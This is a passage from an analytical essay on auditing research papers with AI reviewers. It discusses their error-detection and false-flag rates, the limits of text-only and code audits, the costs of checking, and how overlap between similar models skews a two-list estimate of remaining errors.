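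The most informative recent test avoids the training problem by using papers posted after the models' training data ended. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics, and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, catching 81.1% of the errors. With only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 caught 63.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.1%. Readers can therefore conclude little from an AI audit that found nothing unless the auditor names the model and publishes the instructions.

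Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies. On machine-learning papers, 9 of the 69 objections from GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions were clearly false. Mathematical objections were the least reliable, with 67% of those from the leading systems judged false. This rate is hard to reconcile with *To Err Is Human*, where human checkers confirmed 83.2% of flags and most flags concerned mathematics. The two studies used different models and judged flags differently. Zubeldia and colleagues used software to assess mathematical objections, and their only human check covered planted errors in a single paper. The discrepancy is another reason to have a person confirm flags before counting them.

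### Errors that the text does not reveal

These scores cover only errors that a reader could find in the manuscript. They leave out bugs in code and, as Zhang and Abernethy note, problems such as unreliable raw data and mistakes in essential references. Several of the most important errors in AI safety were in code, including METR's unintended penalty, the speedup bug in the AI 2027 model and the shortened stories in the RLHF paper. A text-only audit would probably have missed all three, although it might have caught the false equation for best-of-n sampling.

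Giving the AI the code helps. The AI agents in Li and colleagues' study read papers and public code from 1,149 machine-learning projects without running the code, and the best agent cost an average of $1.26 per run. The agents were good at spotting visible failures but often couldn't locate the exact fault. The study can't provide a two-list estimate of the total because nobody checked whether the agents' unmatched findings were real. Both lists came from outside the original teams, so they can't be used to estimate what insiders would have caught.

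Sometimes the code reveals a problem that the paper never mentions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a method for simulating molecules. An AI reviewer noticed that the program passed a matrix to an equation solver without checking that the solver could handle it. When the reviewer tried an unsuitable matrix, the program crashed.

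But public code is often not enough to repeat an experiment. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories that AI research agents had produced, and 79 lacked the dataset or saved model an auditor would need.

### How cheap checking changes the comparison

At less than $0.50 per paper, the checker from *To Err Is Human* could process all 1,178 safety papers covered by *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* for under $600. If it flagged mistakes at the same rate as in *To Err Is Human*, it would produce about 5,500 flags. Checking them all would take a person nearly 1,400 hours at 15 minutes each. An outsider can therefore afford to search the whole field, but most of the work is now in deciding which flags are correct.

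Authors can use the same tools before they publish. Google's tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions to the ICML and STOC conferences before the deadlines. Among the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower rate would mean that it helped authors fix many errors before outsiders could find them.

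Insiders can also use AI to check unreleased code and data. Suppose a set of papers has 100 errors, of which 60 are detectable from public material and 40 only from private material. If AI raises outsiders' success rate on the public errors from 10% to 80%, they find 48 errors instead of 6, but none of the private ones. Insiders with an 80% success rate on both kinds find 80. If insiders check first and fix what they find, only 12 of the remaining 20 errors are detectable from public material.

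Outsiders may not find many of those 12 if they use a similar model. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals and found that the criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers. The criticisms included matters of judgement as well as errors, but the overlap suggests that AI reviewers tend to notice the same things.

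That similarity would also undermine the two-list method. Suppose insiders and outsiders separately ran the same model on the papers, and each found 48 of the 60 publicly detectable errors, with 46 in common. The formula would estimate the total at 48 × 48 ÷ 46, or about 50 errors. The two groups would have found 50 between them, so the investigator would conclude that none were left, when there were still 10. Using different models for the two lists would reduce this problem, and having people compile one list without AI would reduce it further.
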